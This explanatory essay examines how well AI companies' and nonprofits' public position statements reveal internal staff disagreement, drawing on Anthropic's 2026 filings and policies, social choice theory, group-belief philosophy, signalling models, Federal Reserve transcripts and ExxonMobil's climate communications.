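# What AI organizations' public position statements reveal about internal disagreement

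## Who speaks for an AI organization, and in what kinds of statement

Companies that build artificial intelligence publish their views on how dangerous the technology is, which laws governments should pass and how fast the work should go. So do the nonprofit groups that test, study or oppose what the companies build. A position statement is a text of this kind that an organization issues in its own name or that its leaders issue on its behalf. Sometimes the people who work there clearly don't all share the stated position, though outsiders often assume they do. For example, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that neither Anthropic nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

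An organization's house view is the position it adopts as its own, whether or not most of its staff hold it. Internal consensus is broad private agreement among the staff, which is different from silence or willingness to go along. A position statement gives the house view more or less by definition. It may also match the internal consensus, but the text rarely contains evidence of whether it does.

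### The organizations

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has released many of its own models for anyone to download.

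The nonprofits are far smaller. METR tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and what dangers that creates. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts of how AI development may unfold. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute organize public statements and press for regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is older than any of the companies' laboratories, campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligent AI.

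### Nine kinds of statement

Anthropic is a convenient example because in the second half of 2026 it issued nearly every kind of statement an AI company can, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was involved in many of them.

The simplest kind of statement is the company post, which policy or communications staff usually draft and executives and lawyers clear. In July 2026 Microsoft led a joint letter defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Three days after the letter's date, Anthropic published its own post, *Our position on open-weights models*, in which it warned about misuse and denied ever having advocated a ban. Barring fraud, such a post binds nobody, and the company can later publish a different position.

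It is harder to tell whom a chief executive speaks for in an essay. Amodei publishes his on a personal website and writes in the first person, but he switches between "I" and "we". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes "I have become convinced" that the risks call for more prudence, and in the next sentence "We must slow the pace." That "we" could be Anthropic, the industry or everybody, though a few lines earlier, where "we" have tried to put caution ahead of speed, it is clearly Anthropic. In the November sequel, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation and then lists steps the company has already taken, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The steps are company decisions, but the principles commit Amodei himself, and commit the company only as far as he can win its support. Outsiders cannot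 see who else approves such an essay, though presumably lawyers read anything a chief executive publishes around a share sale.

Policy staff and lobbyists write letters, testimony and sometimes whole draft bills for lawmakers. In 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists circulated a bill that grew out of a company proposal with the same title as Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so the executive's voice and the company's were already hard to separate. *Politico* published the draft in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads the federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices, and that it left out things Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because the ideas in Amodei's pacing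 essay were too new to have become policy language.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, was less charitable. He found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. Mowshowitz, just as hostile, concedes that nobody who circulates a bill is offering their ideal law. The draft is decent evidence of what Anthropic was prepared to ask for that autumn, but not of what Amodei thought the world needed, since he had published something more demanding in September. The draft did not bind even Anthropic, and four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of it.

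A safety framework is a company's published policy on the gravest risks, covering which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the independent research center GovAI. Under the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

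People disagree about how far such a framework binds the company. Anthropic calls its own "voluntary" and deals with legal duties, such as those under California's AI safety law SB 53, in separate documents. It also revises the framework often. Anthropic's (2026) change log and the July text together list five versions between February and July 2026. Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee, insists in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post from the day of the February rewrite, that the company could always revise the policy, but grants that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself in advance. A commenter on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong recalls that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, had called the policy an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. That is one person's memory, but it fits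 Karnofsky's concession.

When companies release a model, they usually publish a safety report, often called a "system card," with test results and a judgment of the risks. Anthropic also issues a broader Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft it, colleagues comment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Anthropic binds itself to a limited extent by promising either to keep to the safeguards it describes or to report any departures from them. GovAI's analysts still consider this largely self-reporting.

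Investor filings are the most binding kind of statement. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, normally on Form S-1, and describe what could go wrong. Lawyers and finance staff write most of the form, the top executives and a majority of the directors sign it, and investors can sue over misleading content. The Commission does not vouch for its accuracy, as a notice on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) pointed out that they include the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," a concern that Anthropic acknowledges exists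 "within our organization." Shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed, so lawyers have good reason to list remote dangers as well as likely ones, and the presence of a warning does not indicate how probable the danger is.

The organizers of a joint letter settle its wording, and each signer decides only whether to sign. The letter commits nobody to do anything. Willison describes two from July 2026 that look similar but have different kinds of signers. The signers of Microsoft's letter were 235 companies, with OpenAI a late addition. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, signing as individuals, asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it, so an employee letter does not necessarily oppose management.

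The people named on a research paper write it and are responsible for its claims, although their employer may have reviewed it before release. An author's listed affiliation shows where the author works, but the company may have no view on the paper's conclusion.

The last kind of statement is the employee post with a disclaimer that the writer speaks for themselves and not for the employer. According to Nolan's account of the Coxon resignation, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, opened a thread on extinction risk with such a disclaimer in September 2026. Karnofsky's reads "All views are my own, not Anthropic's." The writer is the only visible approver, and the post does not bind the company. The disclaimer does not indicate how much the writer knows, though. GovAI's analysts credit Karnofsky with leading the rewrite of the policy the post explains.

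### What a reader may want to learn

People reading these texts tend to confuse three questions: what the leaders believe, what the staff believe, and what the organization will do.

Anthropic's safety framework includes a table that sets two different kinds of statement side by side. One column lists Anthropic's plans "as a company," and another lists more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it writes that it cannot commit to following unilaterally. For AI that could automate AI research itself, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not do much to bring about a catastrophe, and adds that this probably means controls on the chief executive too. In its own plans, it promises comprehensive logs of critical development work, ambitious security research, alignment tests and published reports,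 and says it cannot guarantee how safe AI that advanced would be. The recommendations are the better guide to what Anthropic's leaders think safety would take, while the plans are the better guide to how the company will act. Neither column includes what staff think of the plans or the recommendations.

Leaders' beliefs are often the easiest of the three to find, since leaders write essays and give interviews. Nolan's article on the S-1 gives Amodei's own estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity as between 10 and 25 percent. Quoting that estimate as Anthropic's would be a mistake, and quoting it as the average of its employees' estimates would be a worse one.

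An organization's conduct depends on who holds power, and Anthropic's S-1 is more useful for learning that than any essay. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. After the share sale, a special share controlled by the founders will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Employees will get a class of stock with votes "only on certain limited matters." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust, which gives employees some power. But they would have no vote on a particular product launch, even if all of them opposed it.

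Even statements about conduct go out of date quickly. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, with the exception of letting outside evaluators work inside the company. About a month later, Amodei announced the training delay. The policy may have changed, or lawyers may have kept promises that might cost shareholders money out of the prospectus, and the two texts alone are not enough to tell which.

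### Four things people call disagreement

News of a "split" inside an AI company can refer to quarrels of quite different kinds. Imagine a laboratory with 400 staff.

Some people within an AI organization disagree over facts, especially how likely a catastrophe is. One researcher might put the chance at 2 percent and another at 30. People who agree on the likelihood can still disagree over strategy. Two engineers might both say 20 percent, but one wants to stop building while the other wants to hurry so that a less careful rival doesn't get there first. People also disagree over how much to say in public. Two members of the policy team might both think the company should stop, but only one would tell Congress so. Some disagreement is about whether to trust the organization's leaders. An engineer might agree with every line of the safety framework but expect the chief executive to drop it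 as soon as a competitor pulls ahead.

A statement that settles one kind of disagreement can leave others open or make them worse. If a chief executive publishes a high estimate of the danger from AI, the company's official view of the risk moves closer to that of its most worried staff, but those staff can then ask why the company keeps building it. Disagreements about candor are especially hard to see in official texts, because when the side that wants to say less wins, readers can't tell that anything was left out. Companies also have little reason to announce that their employees distrust their leaders.

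### Why agreement and silence look the same from outside

Suppose the imaginary laboratory publishes a post against a bill. All 400 people may agree with it. Perhaps 240 agree, and the other 160 would have backed the bill. Perhaps only the 30 people in the policy team and the executive offices care much either way, and the rest disagree or have no settled opinion but accept that the decision belongs to someone else. Or most of the staff may object but keep quiet, because they fear for their jobs or shares, or think they can do more good by staying on good terms with management. In each case the public sees one post with the company's name on it and no objections attached.

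A company can publish a statement with the consent of very few people. At Anthropic, two officers can ordinarily approve a Risk Report, although the company promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees and ask for their criticism. That criticism goes to the two officers, then to the board and the trust. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the criticism, so the public report could be the same whether employees strongly disagreed or readily agreed.

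Signature counts are limited evidence of internal disagreement. The 1,324 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* told the public something about themselves, but the list doesn't show why their other colleagues did not sign. Some will have disagreed with the letter, some will never have read it, and others will have agreed with all of it but chosen not to sign.

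## How much a statement can reveal about the people behind it

A laboratory could poll all its staff, report the results honestly, and still end up with a position that most of them reject.

### When majorities contradict themselves

Suppose three people run a laboratory and have agreed to proceed with a new model only if its safeguards are adequate and rivals would go ahead anyway. They answer as follows:

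| | Safeguards adequate? | Rivals would go ahead anyway? | Proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member applies the rule correctly. Two of the three think the safeguards are adequate, and two of the three think rivals would go ahead, but only A wants to proceed. If the laboratory votes on the two reasons and bases its decision on the results, it proceeds although most of its members don't want to. If it votes directly on the decision, it stops, even though the majority's answers on the two reasons support proceeding.

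Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma and give a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. One majority believes the danger is serious, a different majority believes the device works, and a third believes the loss of pay is bearable. But all three employees oppose the sacrifice, because each rejects one of these reasons.

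List and Pettit prove that no voting rule fully escapes the problem. They consider methods that accept any combination of rational individual views (universal domain), count everybody equally (anonymity) and treat every question the same way (systematicity). No such method can guarantee collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows logically from its other judgments).

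Groups whose members disagree can reach a consistent position in several ways, but each gives something up. They can vote on the reasons and accept whatever decision follows. They can endorse only what every member accepts, which leaves gaps where members differ. Coalition texts, worded so that people with different views can all sign, do much the same. Groups can also let one person or a few people decide, as List and Pettit think corporations implicitly do with their directors. AI companies mostly work in this last way, so a company's position may be consistent because a few executives decided it.

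The dilemma disappears if members line up on a single scale, for instance from most to least worried, so that on every question the people who say yes all stand on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority's answers are then those of the person in the middle. It matters whether AI researchers line up like this. If 240 of the 400 staff in the imaginary laboratory accept each of the two reasons, the number who want to proceed depends on how much the two groups overlap. It is 240 if they are the same people, about 144 if the two opinions are unrelated, and only 80 if the groups overlap as little as possible. A reader who knew only that 60 percent of staff accepted each reason wouldn't know whether most supported the decision.

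The theorem shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. List and Pettit also consider only yes-or-no judgments, whereas people at AI companies often disagree about matters of degree, such as how likely a catastrophe is.

### What it means for a company to believe something

Philosophers disagree about whether an organization can believe something that none of its members believes. Gilbert (2015) argues in *Joint Commitment* that it can. People become jointly committed when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others and all of them know it. They can jointly commit to believing something "as a body," which for Gilbert means acting and talking like a single believer. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not show amazement when Joe announces an important proof. Neither can cancel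 the commitment alone, and each may rebuke the other for breaking it.

Few employees express readiness to adopt a particular company position. But Gilbert allows that people can first commit to letting one of them decide for all, as when a wife tells her husband to choose where they go. Taking a job could be a similar commitment, with new employees accepting that executives will set the company's position. That position would then be the company's belief even if few people there held it, and colleagues could fairly rebuke an engineer who contradicted it at a conference without adding "speaking for myself." If that is right, staff who repeat the company's position may only be keeping to that commitment.

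Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks accounts of this kind attribute beliefs to groups too readily. In *Group belief* (Oxford University Press), Lackey describes a lightly fictionalized version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All its directors believe that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, but because of the money at stake, they jointly accept the opposite as the company's official position and publish it. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would sincerely believe what it published, but Lackey thinks it is obviously lying.

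*On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) discusses Lackey's own account, on which a group's belief depends on what a significant share of its "operative members" believe. In a company, these are roughly the people with authority over the matter. Suppose the executives of the 400-person laboratory sincerely think a bill is harmful and 300 engineers think it is good. The laboratory's post against the bill is honest, even though there is no internal consensus. Now suppose the executives privately favor the bill and oppose it only to please investors, while the engineers dislike it. The post is then a lie, even though most of the staff agree with it. So even proof that a company means what it publishes would not show what its employees think.

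A company can also commit itself to a claim that nobody there has considered. Lackey (2017), in *Group Assertion*, imagines a hired spokesperson for Philip Morris. A journalist asks about a disease that no one at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson answers that smoking does not cause it. The company has then asserted that claim. Lackey requires that the spokesperson intend to convey the claim, have authority over that subject, and speak in virtue of that authority. Members need not approve of the claim. A police recruit who joins a sexist department to undermine its rules is still a member, and the department's spokesperson still speaks for the department even though the recruit disagrees.

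These conditions settle whether many of the texts that AI companies and their employees produce commit the company. A lobbyist who carelessly misstates the company's view in testimony still commits it, because carelessness doesn't remove the lobbyist's authority to speak for the company. An employee who posts with a personal-capacity disclaimer does not commit the company. Amodei's essays are harder to classify, because a chief executive clearly has the authority but may not be using it on a personal website.

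The philosopher Neri Marsili objects in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* that Lackey's account cannot distinguish what a group states from what it implies, or lying from misleading. Marsili argues that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. On this stricter view, a company that begins a post with "we believe" may suggest that its staff agree without asserting that they do.

### Cheap talk

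Economists have studied how much a listener should believe a speaker who has a stake in the answer. The standard model is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's, from 1982. In it, a sender knows a fact and can send any message about it without penalty, which makes the message cheap talk. The receiver does not know the fact but knows which way the sender would like to mislead, and by how much.

Suppose a company's unity is the share of staff who agree with its position, from 0 to 1. A reader starts out thinking every value is equally likely and wants to guess correctly, while the company wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the actual guess and the one it wants. The company cannot credibly report the exact figure, because the reader would expect it to inflate it. It can convey at most one of two vague messages, "we are united"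 when the true figure is above 0.3 and "we have our differences" when it is below. The reader guesses 0.65 after the first message and 0.15 after the second. A company at exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages.

Readers therefore learn only a little from the message "we are united", because a company in which a third of the staff agree sends the same message as one in which everybody does. If the company wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers learn nothing from any free message. A company that is recruiting staff and courting investors may well want to exaggerate by that much.

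### Four kinds of cost

A sender can be more convincing by doing something that would hurt anyone who didn't mean it. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backs down or fails to keep a promise. It distinguishes four kinds of cost, which the political scientist Kai Quek also separates and tests experimentally in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

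An organization binds itself when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic's safety framework looked like such a commitment until the company loosened it in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), the new version essentially lets Anthropic release models it has classified as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. A spokeswoman told *Time* that the policy environment had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. The change presumably hurt Anthropic's reputation, though nobody outside can say how much. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, about the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz argued that the bar for changing such rules should be much higher, especially when a pending event prompts the change, and that companies should accept some real disadvantages even when a rule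 has come to look foolish. A promise that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes hard to keep is not much more credible than a statement that commits the company to nothing.

An organization has already incurred sunk costs by the time it publishes a statement. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic could not have recovered the staff time spent on the document by changing its mind afterward.

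The sender continues to incur installment costs into the future. *Decoding Intentions* gives the example of Anthropic holding back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. While it waited, Anthropic gave up customers it might have won.

The sender pays reducible costs up front but can earn them back, depending on what it does later. CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable AI models, whose inner workings people can understand. Anthropic pays researchers to study how its models work internally and recovers some of the expense if their findings improve its products. This possible return makes the signal harder to interpret, since a company with little interest in safety might make the same investment.

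All four are evidence of how serious an organization is, but much weaker evidence of how united it is. The company makes the sacrifice, and a chief executive with firm control can impose it over the objections of most of the staff. A company may even delay a release because its employees are worried, in which case the delay would be a sign of division. Declining to make a sacrifice is also ambiguous. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes AI development as a collective action problem in which even well-intentioned companies may be unable to adopt better practices, so a company that releases quickly may still have many employees who want the whole industry to slow down.

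### The dispute over the paper at OpenAI

Toner was on OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions* came out, and the paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. It noted that safety researchers had received the GPT-4 system card well, but concluded that OpenAI's other actions had overshadowed it. The main one was the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had pushed competitors to hurry and, in some cases, to get around their own safety reviews.

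Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was angry about the paper. Futurism describes an email, seen by the *New York Times*, about a conversation in which he reprimanded Toner for it. Altman thought the paper endangered the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a data breach, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner said in Fortune (2024) that Altman then lied to other board members to try to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

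Axios (2023) calls the paper one source of tension between the board and Altman. The board removed him that November, but he soon returned. The paper was almost certainly not the only source of tension, because Toner also said that over the years directors had gradually stopped believing what Altman told them.

Toner wrote the paper as a CSET researcher, so OpenAI had asserted nothing under Lackey's conditions. Altman worried about how readers would take it, and that was reasonable. Criticism from a director carries weight because directors usually have strong reasons to keep it private. For the same reason, outsiders can't infer much from a director's silence. Readers of the paper in October could tell that one OpenAI director thought a rival had handled a release better, but not that there was a quarrel, which the press reported only after the board had fired Altman.

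### Why people stay quiet or leave

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting one's private views because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that people weigh the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the effect on their reputation, which depends on how many others are already speaking.

Small differences in how willing people are to object can greatly change how many do. Suppose ten researchers all privately oppose a company's position. The first will object whatever happens, the second once one colleague has objected, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have objected. If the second researcher were slightly more cautious and also waited for two others, only the first would object, even though all ten would still privately oppose the position.

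Colleagues misread one another's silence, so executives may sincerely overestimate how much support they have. People can also falsify their views in either direction. At a company that talks constantly about catastrophe, an engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated may pretend to agree. Kuran's model does not establish that any of this happens at a given company, and someone who could easily find another well-paid job has less to fear from disagreeing openly.

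People who are unhappy with an organization can also leave. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving (exit) from staying and complaining (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organization, makes people slower to leave and gives them more reason to complain. When leaving is easy, the members who care most may leave first, and the organization then loses its best critics.

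Departures can make a position statement a more accurate reflection of staff opinion without changing anyone's mind. If 160 of the imaginary laboratory's 400 staff oppose its position and 60 of them resign, the share of opponents drops from 40 percent to about 29 percent. If the company then hires people who like what it has published, the share falls again.

Hirschman also noticed that some organizations affect people whether or not they belong to them. A parent can take a child out of a failing public school but still has to live among badly educated neighbors. Similarly, someone who leaves an AI company because its technology seems dangerous is no safer for having left. This gives worried employees a reason to stay and argue, possibly long after arguing has stopped doing any good. Hirschman was wary of this reasoning because officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the US government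 had often persuaded themselves to stay while their colleagues learned to discount their predictable objections. Such a dissenter might work at a company for years without any public sign of their disagreement.

### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives a way to put numbers on all this. The numbers here are invented. A reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's staff are broadly united behind a policy. The company then publishes a post supporting it. A united company would have published the post with probability 0.9 and a divided one with probability 0.8, since the communications office writes such posts either way. The chance that the company is united is now

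0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

The post raised the reader's estimate that the company is united from 50 percent to 53. Now suppose the company does something that is hard to carry through without the staff's support, such as asking every team to give up part of its bonus to pay for the policy. If the probability of this is 0.6 for a united company and 0.2 for a divided one, the same calculation gives 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 percent. The estimate rises further than it did for the post because the ratio between the two probabilities is 3 instead of 1.125. The reader would learn nothing about unity from an expensive act that both kinds of company were equally likely to perform.

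Not publishing can be more informative than publishing. If the company in the first example had stayed silent, the probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.2, and the reader's estimate would have fallen to 33 percent. Not taking the expensive step in the second example has the same effect. When nearly every company would issue a routine post, a company's silence deserves some attention.

After five such posts, the estimate should be closer to 53 percent than 64, because the same few people probably wrote all five under the same instructions. It would reach 64 percent only if each post were independent evidence.

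The calculation also assumes that the reader knows what the act cost. Suppose the reader thinks there is an even chance that the company quietly made up the bonus money elsewhere, so that the announcement cost no more than the post. Averaging the two cases gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, and the estimate drops from 75 percent to 60. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a related problem, in which someone offers a contract but may back out if the alternative is attractive enough, and often only they know how attractive it is. AI companies that promise restraint are in much the same position. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that time the company would have needed anyway.

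## Institutions whose private records were later opened

Outsiders rarely see what an AI company's staff said to one another before the company published a position, so nobody has measured how often the two differ. Researchers have made similar comparisons for a few older institutions whose private records became public years later. The most complete records come from the committee that sets interest rates in the United States.

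### What Federal Reserve officials said and how they voted

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the main short-term interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Nineteen officials take part in its meetings: the governors in Washington, one of whom is the chair, and the presidents of the twelve regional banks. Only twelve vote at each meeting, because most of the regional presidents take turns voting. The Fed publishes the votes soon afterward and word-for-word transcripts about five years later.

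Transcripts from before 1993 are especially useful because the speakers did not expect anyone to read them. Staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and officials believed staff then destroyed the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish transcripts, including those of past meetings.

In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used the committee's private records to study 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Greenspan would propose an interest rate and a "bias," a hint about which way the rate was likely to move next. The other officials then gave their views, and the voting members voted. Meade coded whether each official had agreed with Greenspan in the discussion and compared the results with the votes.

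| | Number counted | Disagreed with Greenspan |
|---|---|---|
| Voters discussing the rate | 728 | 11.8% |
| Non-voters discussing the rate | 477 | 19.3% |
| Voters discussing the bias | 641 | 19.1% |
| Non-voters discussing the bias | 376 | 20.3% |
| Formal votes, on rate and bias together | 732 | 7.5% |

These are corrected figures. The original article put disagreement over the rate at 28 percent for voters and 34 percent for non-voters, and Meade's abstract still gives a figure "on the order of 30 percent," which people still repeat. After two other economists pointed out the problem, Meade published a new table and wrote that the article's substantive conclusions still held. They do, but the gap between what members said and how they voted is much smaller than it first appeared. Comparing 11.8 with 7.5 percent somewhat understates the gap, because a formal vote covered both the rate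 and the bias. Voters objected to the bias alone about 122 times, or once for every six votes.

Officials can have respectable reasons for voting for something they have just argued against. Meade suggests that they may have thought a small disagreement didn't justify a formal dissent, or that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed. They may have wanted to support a chair who had to defend the decision before Congress, or they may have spoken up mainly to influence the next decision. A vote in favor could simply mean that they were willing to accept the proposal. They need not have feared Greenspan or misled anyone about their views.

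Non-voters objected to the rate more often than voters did, but the non-voters were all regional presidents. The governors, who always vote, tended to side with Greenspan. The difference is therefore not good evidence that people speak more freely when they don't have to vote.

Tsang and Yang (2023), in *Agree to Disagree*, looked for the same gap over a longer period, 370 meetings from 1976 to 2018. Only 6.93 percent of the votes were against. They trained a language model to compare each member's remarks with the chair's and predict whether the member would vote no. They used the model's score, from 0 to 1, as a measure of "hidden dissent" and found a good deal of it among members who voted yes. In May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed argued for tighter policy and then voted to leave the rate unchanged. Hidden dissent tended to rise when inflation rose or unemployment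 fell, while the votes followed the economy less closely.

However, the score does not count dissenters. The model learned to recognize disagreement from the few members who voted no, and it would miss anyone who never voiced their objection in the discussion.

Judges behave similarly. Meade cites a study by Epstein, Segal and Spaeth of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found a dissent rate of 40 percent in the justices' private conference votes and only 9 percent in their official decisions. Some justices may have changed their minds between the two votes, perhaps after reading a colleague's draft opinion. Custom also affects official dissent. Members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee dissented in about 17 percent of their official votes in the years after mid-1998, more than twice the rate Meade found at the Fed. This may be just because they found it more normal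 to vote against a decision, not because they disagreed twice as much. Two AI companies with equally divided staff could likewise have very different numbers of public critics.

### What changed when officials knew they had an audience

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) examines whether the Federal Reserve's 1993 decision to publish meeting transcripts made officials more cautious. In its model, committee members want to make the right decision but also want to look competent, so they may keep doubts to themselves if the public will eventually read them. Votes were public before and after 1993, so publishing the transcripts should have affected only the discussion.

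Meade and Stasavage found that after 1993, officials were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts, but they found no detectable effect on votes. They also describe fewer interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks in meetings, and more prepared statements.

The raw counts are less clear-cut. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's data for voting members but excludes 1993 because it is unclear what officials expected that year.

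| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions given by voting members | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreed aloud with Greenspan's rate | 48 | 27 |
| Disagreed aloud, then voted for it | 27 | 16 |
| Dissented in the formal vote | 35 | 13 |

Formal dissents fell by 63 percent and spoken ones by only 44 percent, although the votes had been public all along. Something other than the transcripts must have made the committee more agreeable, or at least made it look that way. Meade and Stasavage's statistical controls may account for that other influence, but it makes the before-and-after comparison less convincing. The share of officials who disagreed aloud and then voted for Greenspan's rate also changed little, from 56 percent in the earlier period to 59 percent in the later one.

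Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, offer other explanations. New members were more moderate, and Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement. They note that disagreement was already rare and fell only a little. In their own study, they went through every transcript from 1978 to 2007 and counted the sentences containing words associated with reasoning. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3 percent before the change to 18.6 percent after it, but most of the rise began when Greenspan became chair in 1987. After they controlled for who was chair and other conditions, they found no significant effect of publication.

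This doesn't quite answer Meade and Stasavage, because people can give plenty of reasons while all supporting the chair. Publication probably still made some officials less willing to object, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The real debate may also have moved out of the official meetings. Swank and colleagues think that officials who want to appear united will respond to published transcripts by talking before they meet. Greenspan had predicted this to Congress. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, later recalled that Greenspan used to visit governors before meetings to secure their votes. Greenspan later did this at a Monday board meeting, which the regional presidents did not attend and where discussion was much livelier than in the official meeting the next day. Meyer's account is consistent with the drop in governors' spoken objections from 17 to 5 between the two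 periods, but he could not have seen whether the same thing happened before 1993.

If this explanation is right, a written record can start to show less disagreement without anyone changing their mind. The same could happen at an AI company whose employees expect journalists or lawyers to read their messages one day. They might raise their frankest objections only by phone, and a later reader of the messages would see more agreement than there was.

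The chair's influence is another reason not to read a committee's decision as the average of its members' opinions. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the committee's decision has historically moved almost one-for-one with the policy change the chair wanted, and has depended only weakly on what other members wanted. The chair probably gets their way in part and in part is good at proposing what the others will accept, since Alan Blinder, a former vice chair, wrote that even a dominant chair sometimes has to shift position to keep wavering members on board. An outsider who knew only the decision could make a good guess at the chair's view, but not at anyone else's.

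### What ExxonMobil wrote for different readers

At the Fed, researchers can compare what the same person said and did within a single meeting. For most companies, they have only documents written by different people at different times. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) is the best-known study of this kind. It covers 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, which the two companies formed when they merged in 1999. The documents include internal papers, scientific publications and "advertorials," which were paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written in the style of opinion articles.

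They coded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. The percentages below leave out documents with no position.

| | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
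| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81 percent expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes conclude that the company misled the public.

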